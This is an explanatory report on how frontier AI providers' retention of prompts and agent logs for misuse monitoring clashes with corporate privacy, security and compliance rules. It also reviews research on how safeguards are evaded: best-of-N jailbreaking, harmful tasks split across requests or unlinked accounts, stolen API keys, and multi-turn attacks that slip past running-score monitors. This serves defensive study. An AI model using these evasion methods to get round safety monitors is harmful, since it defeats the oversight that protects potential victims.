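# Conflicts between AI safety controls and corporate security, privacy and compliance rules

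## What AI safety controls need and what other corporate functions forbid

AI safety controls conflict with corporate security, privacy and compliance rules when a company needs a record of what people and software do with an AI model but must also keep that record small, delete it soon or limit who can read it. The provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the model in its own work or products. Both may keep safety logs, which are stored records of prompts (what goes into the model), outputs (what comes back) and the actions of AI agents. AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a company database.

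Safety logs are used for misuse monitoring and agent monitoring. In misuse monitoring, software or people analyse prompts and outputs to find users who are using a model to cause harm, for example to write malware. Agent monitoring means recording and checking what an agent does, to catch actions its user did not want or authorise. But the logs may contain a patient's diagnosis or a company's unpublished accounts, and privacy officers, security engineers and lawyers have good reasons for wanting such material deleted. The disagreement became public in 2026, when Anthropic required thirty days of data retention for its most capable models, including for customers whose data it had agreed not to keep.

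### The path of a request

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI agent to draft a settlement letter. Before the letter is finished, several organisations have to decide what to do with the text.

1. The insurer's application takes the prompt and attaches what the task seems to need, here the claimant's file with a doctor's report in it. The insurer decides what the application may collect and whether to keep its own copy. On Google's cloud platform this kind of logging is off until the customer turns it on, as Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains. Microsoft offers administrators a switch that lets Purview, its compliance software, store prompts and responses for audits, insider-risk investigations and searches for evidence in litigation.

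2. The request travels to the model, either straight to the provider or through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which offers models from several companies. The route settles who holds the data. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor (in EU law, the party that handles personal data on another's behalf) when a customer calls its own interface or uses Claude in Microsoft Foundry. On Bedrock the processor is Amazon. Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, one that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages, and the processor differs accordingly.

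3. The model writes its answer, and classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of harm, check the exchange. Whoever runs the classifiers decides whether to store the text, only the score, or neither. Checking each request alone and then discarding its content is single-request screening.

4. The agent acts. It may look up the claimant in a database or call an outside service, and each tool can leave another copy behind. OpenAI warns customers that data sent to a third party's tool server falls under that party's retention policy. Here the insurer decides which tools the agent may reach.

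5. If a classifier flags the exchange, somebody decides who may read it. Microsoft lets authorised employees see prompts only after its system has flagged them or linked them to a potentially abusive pattern. Those employees look up individual request numbers from secured workstations, with a manager's approval each time. For models that run in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are there too.

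6. The holder of the log decides whether to pass it on, what else to use it for, and when to delete it. Storage does not imply free use: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all undertake not to train models on business customers' content without permission.

The answers can change while the technology stays the same. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers of Bedrock, which is run by the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs if they wanted to use Claude Fable 5. Data for earlier Claude models had stayed inside Amazon's systems. AWS's *Data retention* now describes a different arrangement, in which AWS keeps the content, its own staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires, and Anthropic receives none of the content. AWS, rather than Anthropic, would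 now be able to read the insurer's letter.

### What the safety functions need

Misuse monitoring depends most on the decisions to store requests and to read them. Some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. To find such patterns, a provider needs cross-request detection, the analysis of many requests together across sessions or accounts, which requires storing the requests for a time.

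Agent monitoring needs a record of actions as well as conversations, because a harmless-looking conversation can accompany a harmful action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the events worth logging: incoming and outgoing messages, tool calls, permission checks, uses of credentials, changes to the agent's memory and network requests. Most agents write these to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, so the paper recommends append-only storage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that each record also connect an action to the request that started it, the permission that covered it and the data it touched. In the insurer's case, the log should show why the agent opened the claimant's medical report, which is hard to do without recording that the report exists.

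Law and technical standards also support record-keeping and human oversight, though loosely. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them during use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that neither article prescribes a log of an agent's session. The AI Security Verification Standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, is more specific. It calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision for security-critical actions.

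Outside evaluation depends on shared information. Auditors have to reconstruct which rules and software were in force when an agent acted, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving them the policy and model versions, the scope of the agent's credentials, and any human overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, the reason for it, the responsible provider and the available remedy. Limiting what each party sees is sensible, since an auditor can often check a control without reading the claimant's file.

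Incident reporting is harder with limited records, because nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping complete activity logs for a default initial period, and longer if an investigation needs more time. These logs include the inputs and outputs of the filters and other software around the model. The company can then include a redacted version in the report it sends out, but it still has to store the full log until the investigation ends.

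### What the other functions protect

Privacy staff protect the people described in the data. Many of these people never used the model and had no chance to object, such as a claimant whose doctor's report was part of a prompt. Privacy staff ask what purpose each item serves and want it deleted once that purpose has ended.

Information security teams protect a company's systems and the secrets in them, which gives them reasons both to keep agent logs and to limit copies of them. An intruder who takes over an agent will want to erase the traces, so security engineers want logs that resist tampering. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a complete agent log as a high-value target, since it may hold the full task, the model's intermediate reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access tokens. A security team can therefore support agent monitoring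 and still oppose keeping a second copy of the log at the provider.

The legal function has to honour confidentiality clauses with clients, preserve evidence when a court orders it, and consider who could later demand the log. Compliance has to show regulators, auditors and customers that the company does what it has said it does. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists some of the benchmarks: SOC 2, an independent examination of a company's controls; ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, standards for managing information security and privacy; and statutes such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American health-privacy law HIPAA.

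Compliance sometimes favours keeping data. Through its Compliance API, an interface for company administrators, Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines for six years unless the customer has set a shorter period or has zero data retention for those sessions. A deployer may thus refuse to let its provider hold a prompt for thirty days while arranging to hold the same prompt itself for much longer. These positions are consistent if the objection is about custody, meaning who physically and legally controls the data. Much of the later argument is about custody.

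### Zero data retention and the default periods

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. Customers usually have to apply for it. Under its version, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses "at rest" after returning the answer. "At rest" means in durable storage, so a short-lived copy in working memory does not break the promise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that OpenAI personnel cannot review the content.

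The exceptions matter as much as the promise:

- Legal duties override it. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting, whatever the customer's agreement.
- Flagged content may survive. Under a ZDR agreement Anthropic may still keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years.
- The promise covers content and leaves out much that a provider derives from it. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers.
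- Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic's batch service, which processes large jobs in the background, holds data for 29 days. On Google Cloud a customer has to avoid or switch off several features one by one, and there is no way to stop Google Search grounding, which lets a model consult the search engine, from storing queries for up to three days.
- Some models fall outside it. Anthropic excludes its covered models, the ones it considers capable enough to require retention for safety, unless it has expressly authorised an exception. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models from particular customers, with written notice.

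Customers without such an agreement get the defaults. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives thirty days as the maximum for ordinary content sent through its programming interface (API). The company's developer documentation says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for covered models. The two statements are compatible if thirty days is only a maximum, but a deployer that has to give its own clients a figure would do better to rely on its contract.

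Google's retention period depends on how the customer accesses the model. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets 55 days for developers who use the Gemini API, while Google applies other periods to its cloud customers. Amazon's depends on the model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft's privacy documentation for Foundry does not give a number of days, but a moderator on Microsoft Q&A (2025) said the period was up to 30.

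| Service | Default for ordinary content | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Deletion within 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect against harm |
| Google, Gemini API | 55 days | Google employees may review it |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | No logging for abuse monitoring | Prompts up to 90 days |
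| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from other companies, such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | Up to 30 days | Google employees may review it |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's closed models | No storage for abuse detection | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and its successors | Up to 30 days | AWS employees may review it |
| Microsoft Foundry | No storage for abuse monitoring | A sample, for a period Microsoft does not specify |

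Whether a customer's use is logged can depend more on the type of contract than on the risk. Google's 90-day logging applies only to customers who accepted its standard online terms. Those who negotiated a Master Agreement, presumably the larger ones, are exempt by default. That may be reasonable if Google knows these customers better, but a negotiated contract doesn't make a stolen account at a large company any less dangerous.

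### Three kinds of conflict

Different kinds of conflict need different remedies. In some, an organisation cannot obey both rules. For example, an administrator on Amazon Bedrock can impose a policy that requires everyone in the organisation to set data retention to "none", but Claude Fable 5 requires a setting that permits retention and human review. When an employee calls the model from such an account, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. The organisation has to change its policy, obtain an exemption or do without the model. A company committee can change the no-retention rule if it is the company's own, but not if it comes from a statute or a regulator.

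A safety control can also break a contractual promise. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to retain and review data from covered models, and state that this "supersedes any modified retention commitments (e.g., ZDR)". Anthropic therefore does not breach its contract with the insurer by retaining data. But if the insurer has assured its corporate clients that its AI supplier stores nothing, it breaks that promise as soon as it switches to a covered model, because those clients have not agreed to Anthropic's terms. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that retention requirements clash with many organisations' commitments to the people they serve. The difficulty is real, although OpenAI was announcing a competing design at the time.

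In other cases a control is lawful and disclosed in the contract but still defeats another function's purpose. Security teams use customer-managed keys, which are encryption keys that the customer controls and can withdraw, so that they can make their data in another company's cloud unreadable at any time. Google does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with those keys, so if a customer withdraws its key after a security scare, any flagged prompts in the logs may remain readable for up to 90 days. Lawyers would have nothing to object to, so any remedy would have to come from engineering.

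Health privacy rules in the United States mostly allow AI providers to keep safety logs, but complying with them limits the features customers can use and adds administrative work. HIPAA lets a provider retain patient information with safeguards such as encryption, access controls and audit records, although deployers often assume that it forbids any retention. Anthropic tells healthcare customers who have signed its standard health-data agreement that they do not also need zero data retention. OpenAI likewise lets customers with such an agreement process patient data on eligible services, even where it retains content for safety. Anthropic rejects most requests from these customers that use services outside the agreement, including batch processing and code execution. Because this restriction covers an organisation's whole account, a hospital that wants those services for other work has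 to set up a second account.

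## What misuse detection loses when no content is stored

A provider can check requests from customers with zero data retention only while processing them. Anthropic and OpenAI agree that some serious misuse escapes such a check. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which promotes a rival design, also says it needs some context over time. Both companies say that detection needs some memory of past use, but this does not settle whether a provider must store customers' prompts and outputs.

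### Checking one request at a time

In single-request screening, the system blocks a request or sends it for a closer check if the classifier's score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more requests from honest users. Because nearly all users are honest, even a small error rate affects many of them.

A classifier that reads only the latest request can often see the whole conversation, even if the provider has stored none of it. This is because an agent runs in a loop, and at each step the model is sent the conversation so far, including the results from its tools. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary monitor of this kind caught essentially all attacks that stayed within one agent session, with false alarms in 5% of sessions. Much misuse by careless or impatient people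 should therefore remain detectable under zero data retention (ZDR).

Raising an alarm at the right moment is harder than detecting misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent transcripts, some of which contained a harmful task that the user had split into harmless-looking steps. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated these transcripts from honest ones well, with an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But on the split tasks, all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm after the agent's first harmful commitment and before it finished the job. The timing matters because an early alarm may interrupt legitimate work, and an attacker may already have copied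 data by the time a late one is raised.

The exceptions to ZDR preserve little of the data that cross-request detection needs. Anthropic may keep a session that its classifiers have flagged, but cross-request detection depends on sessions that looked harmless at the time, which Anthropic has already deleted.

### Misuse that no single request shows

A user can split a harmful task into innocuous parts, request each part separately and combine the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fifty new, difficult biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly and 50.6% when the researchers split them into parts. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, could barely distinguish the parts of harmful questions from the parts of acceptable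 ones (AUC 0.60).

In repeated probing, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, any one attempt could be a misunderstanding or idle curiosity, but forty in an afternoon are harder to explain innocently. A provider that keeps no record of earlier attempts has to judge each one on its own.

Several accounts can also act together so that no single account's history reveals the misuse. OpenAI's existing ZDR systems judge each interaction individually, and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks they are not designed to detect. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that can be detected only across many requests. In the 2026 experiments by Brown and colleagues, attackers who spread a task over separate sessions could take more than twice as many actions before an ordinary monitor caught them.

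Stolen credentials matter most for the companies that usually obtain ZDR. A provider may have good reason to trust a large bank, but a thief who has the bank's API key, the secret code that identifies its requests, benefits from the same trust. Detecting the theft depends on noticing a change in how the account behaves, which requires a record of its normal behavior. Some of that record, such as request times, volumes and network addresses, isn't content. It may reveal a clumsy thief, but probably not one whose requests blend in with the customer's own.

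### How weak evidence adds up

The value of memory is easiest to see in a calculation with hypothetical figures. Suppose that one account in 100,000 is malicious, and that the provider is watching an account whose requests are slightly suspicious. A malicious user is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to send each of these requests.

Before the first request, the odds that the account is malicious are 1 to 99,999. If the requests are independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after *n* requests the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 99,999.

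| Requests seen | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the account is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 7 | 17 | 0.017% |
| 15 | 438 | 0.4% |
| 23 | 11,223 | 10% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 66% |
| 40 | about 11 million | 99% |

Screening one request at a time does not work against such an account, because a provider that blocked everyone at the first suspicious request would stop about 67,000 honest users for each malicious one. After thirty requests, the provider would be right about two times in three, which is enough to justify a closer look but hardly enough to close the account.

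The calculation can include only requests that the provider can still use. If the account sends one request a day, a thirty-day window is just long enough for the probability to reach 66%. With a fifteen-day window the probability never rises above 0.4%, and with a seven-day window it stays below 0.02%. An automated attack may send thirty requests within an hour, in which case a one-hour window would be enough. A patient attacker who sends one a week leaves only four or five in a thirty-day log, so the probability stays close to zero. The useful length of a window depends on the pace of the misuse and the strength of the evidence. If each request were three times as likely to come from a malicious user as from a legitimate one, eleven requests would be enough to pass 50%.

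A longer window does not help against an attacker who uses many accounts unless the provider can link those accounts. If the attacker spreads the same thirty requests evenly over ten accounts, each account is at about 0.003%.

The formula gives the wrong answer if the requests are not independent. If a faulty script sends the same odd request thirty times, the repeats add no evidence, so the probability is still 0.0015%, but the formula gives 66%. Honest users whose work looks suspicious are a harder problem. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 accounts belong to security testers, who break into systems at the owners' request and whose prompts look just like the attacker's. However many prompts the provider collects, their content cannot raise the probability that an account is the attacker's above 1 in 101, or about 1%. The provider needs other information, such as proof of the customer's identity.

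Dependence between requests can also hide misuse. Each part of a split task may be as common among honest users as among malicious ones, so no part changes the estimated odds of misuse, even though the combination would alarm any expert. A detector has to examine the requests together to catch this.

### What cross-request detectors have caught

The simplest design keeps a small set of prompts for each user. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues scored every prompt in a user's history of up to 400, kept the 30 most suspicious and had a language model judge whether they pointed to misuse. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller classifier trained on such attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on how well the judge can reason about the prompts. Mixing harmless prompts with harmful ones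 still increased false alarms. The design also requires that the provider can trace all the prompts to one person.

Finding accounts that work together takes more machinery. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 does it in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each new request together with its conversation.
2. The system turns the conversation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigns it to a cluster of similar conversations from any account.
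3. Each cluster stores its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
4. If the new request is suspicious, or the cluster has gathered enough moderately suspicious material, a language model reads the related conversations side by side and decides whether to refuse the request.

Most requests never reach the fourth step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no delay. The researchers hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic and compared the new monitor with one that checked a single session at a time.

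| Honest traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Single session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Single session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The gain is moderate, and the monitor without memory still caught more than half of the campaigns. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but a single refusal might not stop a determined attacker. Attack conversations would also be much rarer in real traffic than one in a hundred. An error rate of 1.47% means 1,470 refusals for every 100,000 honest conversations, probably more than a provider could impose on its customers or have its staff review.

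Six people who fully understood how the cross-account monitor worked spent two months attacking it. Unexpectedly, it caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks. People who try to get round safeguards tend to reuse variations of the same text, even after they change accounts. More conversation from a single session stopped improving detection after a few thousand words, but related activity from other sessions continued to improve it.

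Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if attackers can keep retrying from accounts the provider cannot link, no monitor that relies on requests alone, even one that remembers them, can reliably stop them while rarely blocking honest users. Against such attackers, checking who opens an account may help more than keeping its prompts for longer.

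### Scores, vectors or text

The calculation with the suspicious account used no stored text. The provider could delete each prompt at once and keep only one number per account, the logarithm of the odds of misuse. It starts at −11.5, rises by 0.405 with each suspicious request and passes zero at the twenty-ninth, when misuse becomes more likely than not. Such a score takes up almost no space and could cover years. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so it has at least the raw data for one. Even if detection needs memory, it does not necessarily need stored content.

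*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a standard running score called CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from each turn of a conversation, never lets the total fall below zero and stops the conversation when the total reaches a set level. In tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, CUSUM raised the alarm in only 12.1% of successful jailbreaks. When an attacker spread the harmful aim over several turns, no turn was suspicious enough to push the total up. The paper covers single conversations rather than traffic from many accounts, but the weakness would carry over, because a running score can only add up what the classifier detected at the time.

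Vectors preserve more. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to give similar vectors to requests that serve the same harmful aim, even when their subjects seem unrelated. The system compares each new request with the vectors of earlier ones and needs neither the old text nor the users' identities. On a test set drawn from 3.62 million requests, it interrupted more than 76% of the harmful tasks that were split across requests, on average at the second or third request, while blocking fewer than 0.2% of legitimate requests. It worked nearly as well when it could store only a quarter of the traffic's vectors, but much worse when it could store only a tenth.

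These results, again from simulated traffic, are the best evidence that a provider can detect split tasks without storing prompts, but they may not satisfy a cautious customer. Sun and colleagues write that accumulating vectors indefinitely conflicts with privacy principles. A law firm could also fairly ask whether a vector computed from a confidential memo is still the client's information, which a promise not to keep "prompts and outputs" does not clearly settle.

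One argument for storing content is that a provider can re-examine it with a better detector. When the provider learns of a new kind of attack, it can search last month's text for earlier cases, whereas last month's scores reflect only what the old classifier could detect. Stored vectors are somewhat more useful than scores, because the provider can search for ones similar to a known attack, but only with the model that produced them. The strength of this argument depends on how often new attack methods appear, and it is considerable now because attackers adapt quickly.

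Fairness to the customer is another reason to keep the text. If a provider suspends a security tester's account, the tester can do little with the fact that the score reached 0.4, while the text might clear up the matter in minutes. Either the provider or the customer could keep it, and the customer may be better placed to do so. OpenAI expects customers to investigate alerts with the information in their own systems and to share what they choose if they appeal.

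The need to investigate is harder to meet without stored content. Once a provider knows that an account belongs to criminals, it has to find out whom they attacked, what they took and which other accounts they used. Scores and vectors can support a first alarm, but scores don't contain victims' names. For the investigation, text is close to indispensable, wherever it is kept, though perhaps only the text of suspicious sessions is needed. Anthropic's EFS and OpenAI's PSP both start from this premise and are meant to let software analyse content that the provider's staff cannot read.

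### Evidence from real operations

The best-known case dates from mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group, which the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored, that targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. According to Brown and colleagues, the attackers used software to divide the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic later reconstructed the campaign from separate agent sessions. The case supports the claim that investigators need records from more than one session, but it doesn't show whether a running score would have detected the campaign as early.

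A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a larger collection of operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha, targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. A lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so it could resume attacks where it had left off. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

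Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, presents this operation as an example of what older ZDR safeguards can miss. It fits the description, but Anthropic does not say how it detected the group. The saved notes could have made detection easier, because an agent that loads a list of targets and stolen passwords at the start of a session puts clear evidence of misuse into a single request. The case also cannot show that Anthropic's 2026 retention rule works, because the rule applies only to covered models and the group used others. Only one case in the threat report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

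The stolen-key cases bear more directly on ZDR. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took an AI key from a company they had broken into and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against political parties and media, mixing the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic stresses that thieves gain cover as well as free computing, because the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. A thirty-day log could hold the whole three-week episode, but a seven-day log would have lost the earliest records before the episode ended. Anthropic does not say whether any of the customers whose keys were stolen had ZDR, or how the thieves were detected.

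### No published comparison

No provider appears to have published detection rates with and without retention. Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's announcement of PSP gives any. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details when it announced PSP in August 2026, but had promised a white paper for September.

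Anthropic has studied how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, records that staff sent the company's leaders a report on the subject on March 29, 2026. In May, Anthropic wrote that, partly because of this analysis, it was undertaking a major project on retention for certain future models. Because the report was internal, customers who then had to accept the new retention rule could not see the analysis behind it.

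A provider could measure how much misuse detection loses when no content is stored, and could do so without exposing anyone's data. It could replay the campaigns it has already found in stored traffic to two systems, one that deletes each request after handling it and one that keeps only scores or vectors. It would then report how many campaigns each system caught, how late it caught them, and how many honest customers it wrongly flagged. The test would somewhat overstate the benefit of retention, because stored data had helped uncover the campaigns it used.

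## The argument over compulsory data retention for frontier models

Anthropic's thirty-day retention rule took effect in June 2026. By September the company was offering a different arrangement to many customers with zero data retention (ZDR). The disagreement was mostly about who should hold the data and who could read it, and much less about whether to monitor at all.

### From a public goal to a rule

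On February 19, Anthropic added an item on data retention to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, now preserved in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of completed and withdrawn items. Anthropic wrote that it offered zero data retention (ZDR) to many customers to give them confidence about sensitive information, but that offering it to all customers "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts" and to learn from real-world use. It wanted principles for deciding which customers should get which retention policy, and a way to keep ZDR use safe as models became more capable. It planned to finish an internal report by April 1 and, within six weeks of finishing, either publish a new goal or announce that it had decided against one.

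The report was ready on March 29. On May 5, Anthropic withdrew the item and set no new goal, saying that other internal processes would keep the work moving without a public deadline. It had meanwhile begun its larger project on retention and promised to explain its thinking publicly. Attentive customers could now expect a change, but could not tell which models it would affect or what it would involve.

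Five weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both subject to the new rule. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and limited Mythos 5 to approved partners.

Three days after the rule took effect, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone to comply with a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using them. The government apparently believed that someone had found a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defended retention as part of the company's protection against jailbreaks, but admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Service resumed on July 1, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).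 Retention was still compulsory, and JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026) renewed its warning to firms in medicine, finance and law.

### What the rule required

Under a rule that took effect on June 9, Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days "on every platform where these models are offered", according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. The rule applied to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and any later model of similar ability that Anthropic designated as a covered model. By November 9, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Older Claude models kept their existing terms. In practice, the rule changed retention only for organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic already stored other customers' conversations for a time.

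Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything other than safety. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) lists the permitted uses as catching new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over many requests, and reducing the classifiers' false alarms. These uses go beyond searching for criminals, because an honest customer's prompt could also be useful to Anthropic if a classifier had blocked it by mistake.

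Under the June text, Anthropic's employees could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that prevented copying or exporting, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Eligible organisations could add customer-managed keys and receive records of who had looked at their data.

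The wording later became looser. A version of the page from after the release of Fable 5.1 says that no staff can read retained conversations by default, but it gives a flag for "potential harm" only as an example of what may lead to a review. Anthropic also no longer mentions the tools that prevent copying. The practice may not have changed, but a customer's lawyers have to rely on the published wording.

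The exceptions to deletion changed as well. In June, Anthropic promised to delete the data automatically after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. The later version exempts anything the automated systems have flagged, even if no one is investigating it. The basic period also varies by document: 30 days on Anthropic's retention page, at least 30 days on its list of covered models, and up to 30 days in Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation. Since flagged content can be kept for up to two years, a deployer should not promise its own clients earlier deletion.

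| Route to the model | What a customer with ZDR had to do | Who held the data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly or on AWS | Turn on retention for chosen workspaces; the others kept ZDR | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Change a setting for the account or for one project | Unclear in June; AWS by September |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Enable retention for the covered model | The customer's Google Cloud environment, according to Anthropic |
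| Microsoft Foundry | Create a separate Azure subscription without ZDR | Anthropic |
| Claude Code through Claude Enterprise | Change the organisation's setting or set up a separate test organisation | Anthropic |

On Bedrock, customers could not find out for certain where their data would be kept. Anthropic wrote that it stayed in the customer's AWS environment, but Amazon warned in its launch post that it would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Chris Farris of the security research firm Securosis suggested that both could be true if Amazon stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. Neither company had confirmed this in writing, however, and according to AWS documentation from the time, Bedrock shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic.

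On July 5, a developer testing the model for Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called* still had to choose the setting that permitted sharing with Anthropic. By September 1, when Fable 5.1 appeared, AWS had introduced the current arrangement, which keeps the content from Anthropic. AWS's current documentation does not specify whether AWS shared any content in June.

### How customers responded

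Microsoft's response attracted the most attention. Babu reported for Reuters on June 10, citing The Verge, that the company was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms, over concerns about customer data and confidential information. According to Kanchwala's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Over Data Retention* (2026), the block applied to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, where other Claude models with ZDR remained available. IT之家's *消息称因数据留存新规，微软限制员工使用Claude Fable 5 AI模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that Microsoft had quickly put Fable 5 on sale to paying customers of Copilot and Foundry. Microsoft could defend selling a model its staff could not use on the grounds that each buyer decides about its own data.

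The report relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft did not immediately comment. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) points out that this was not an outright ban, and that Microsoft had already been moving its developers from Anthropic's Claude Code to Copilot. Commercial rivalry might therefore have contributed, but Microsoft left the other Claude models on the list, which suggests retention was the main problem.

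For companies that handle personal data, the rule created legal work even if they trusted Anthropic. Farris argued that a Bedrock customer now had to treat Anthropic as a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of another data processor. The customer would have to amend its data-processing agreements, update its list of sub-processors and reconsider the legal basis for every use of the model. He also warned European companies about the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. InfoQ quoted a German practitioner on Reddit who called the rule a deal breaker. One anonymous comment is weak evidence of how many companies refused, but the objection makes sense for a company that chose Bedrock to keep its data away from model providers.

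Forrester also noted that the 30-day window matched a White House order on AI companies sharing new models with the government before release, and said this made safety monitoring and possible government visibility "adjacent concepts". The match proves little, since the order covers access to models rather than to customers' prompts. The CLOUD Act is a better reason for concern about government access.

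Security teams also objected to the launch on Bedrock. According to Farris, AWS gave them no warning, and anyone with a suitable key could permit data sharing for a whole account with a single command. Some of these changes were logged under a different name from ordinary Bedrock activity, so existing alarms could miss them. The measure was meant to catch misuse, but it made it easier for one employee to send a company's data outside without the security team noticing. AWS offered a policy that blocked the setting across an organisation, but Farris wrote that the guidance was not available when the models went on sale.

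Customers who could not accept retention everywhere had a few ways to respond:

- They could separate the work. AWS recommended a dedicated Bedrock project for Fable 5, with production systems left under zero retention. Anthropic's workspaces allowed the same division. This helps only if sensitive material stays out of the separate project, which is difficult to ensure when a coding agent reads whatever files it needs.
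- They could stay with an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, and accept weaker performance.
- They could refuse. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, mentions a user whose legal department would not approve Fable 5 because ZDR was unavailable.

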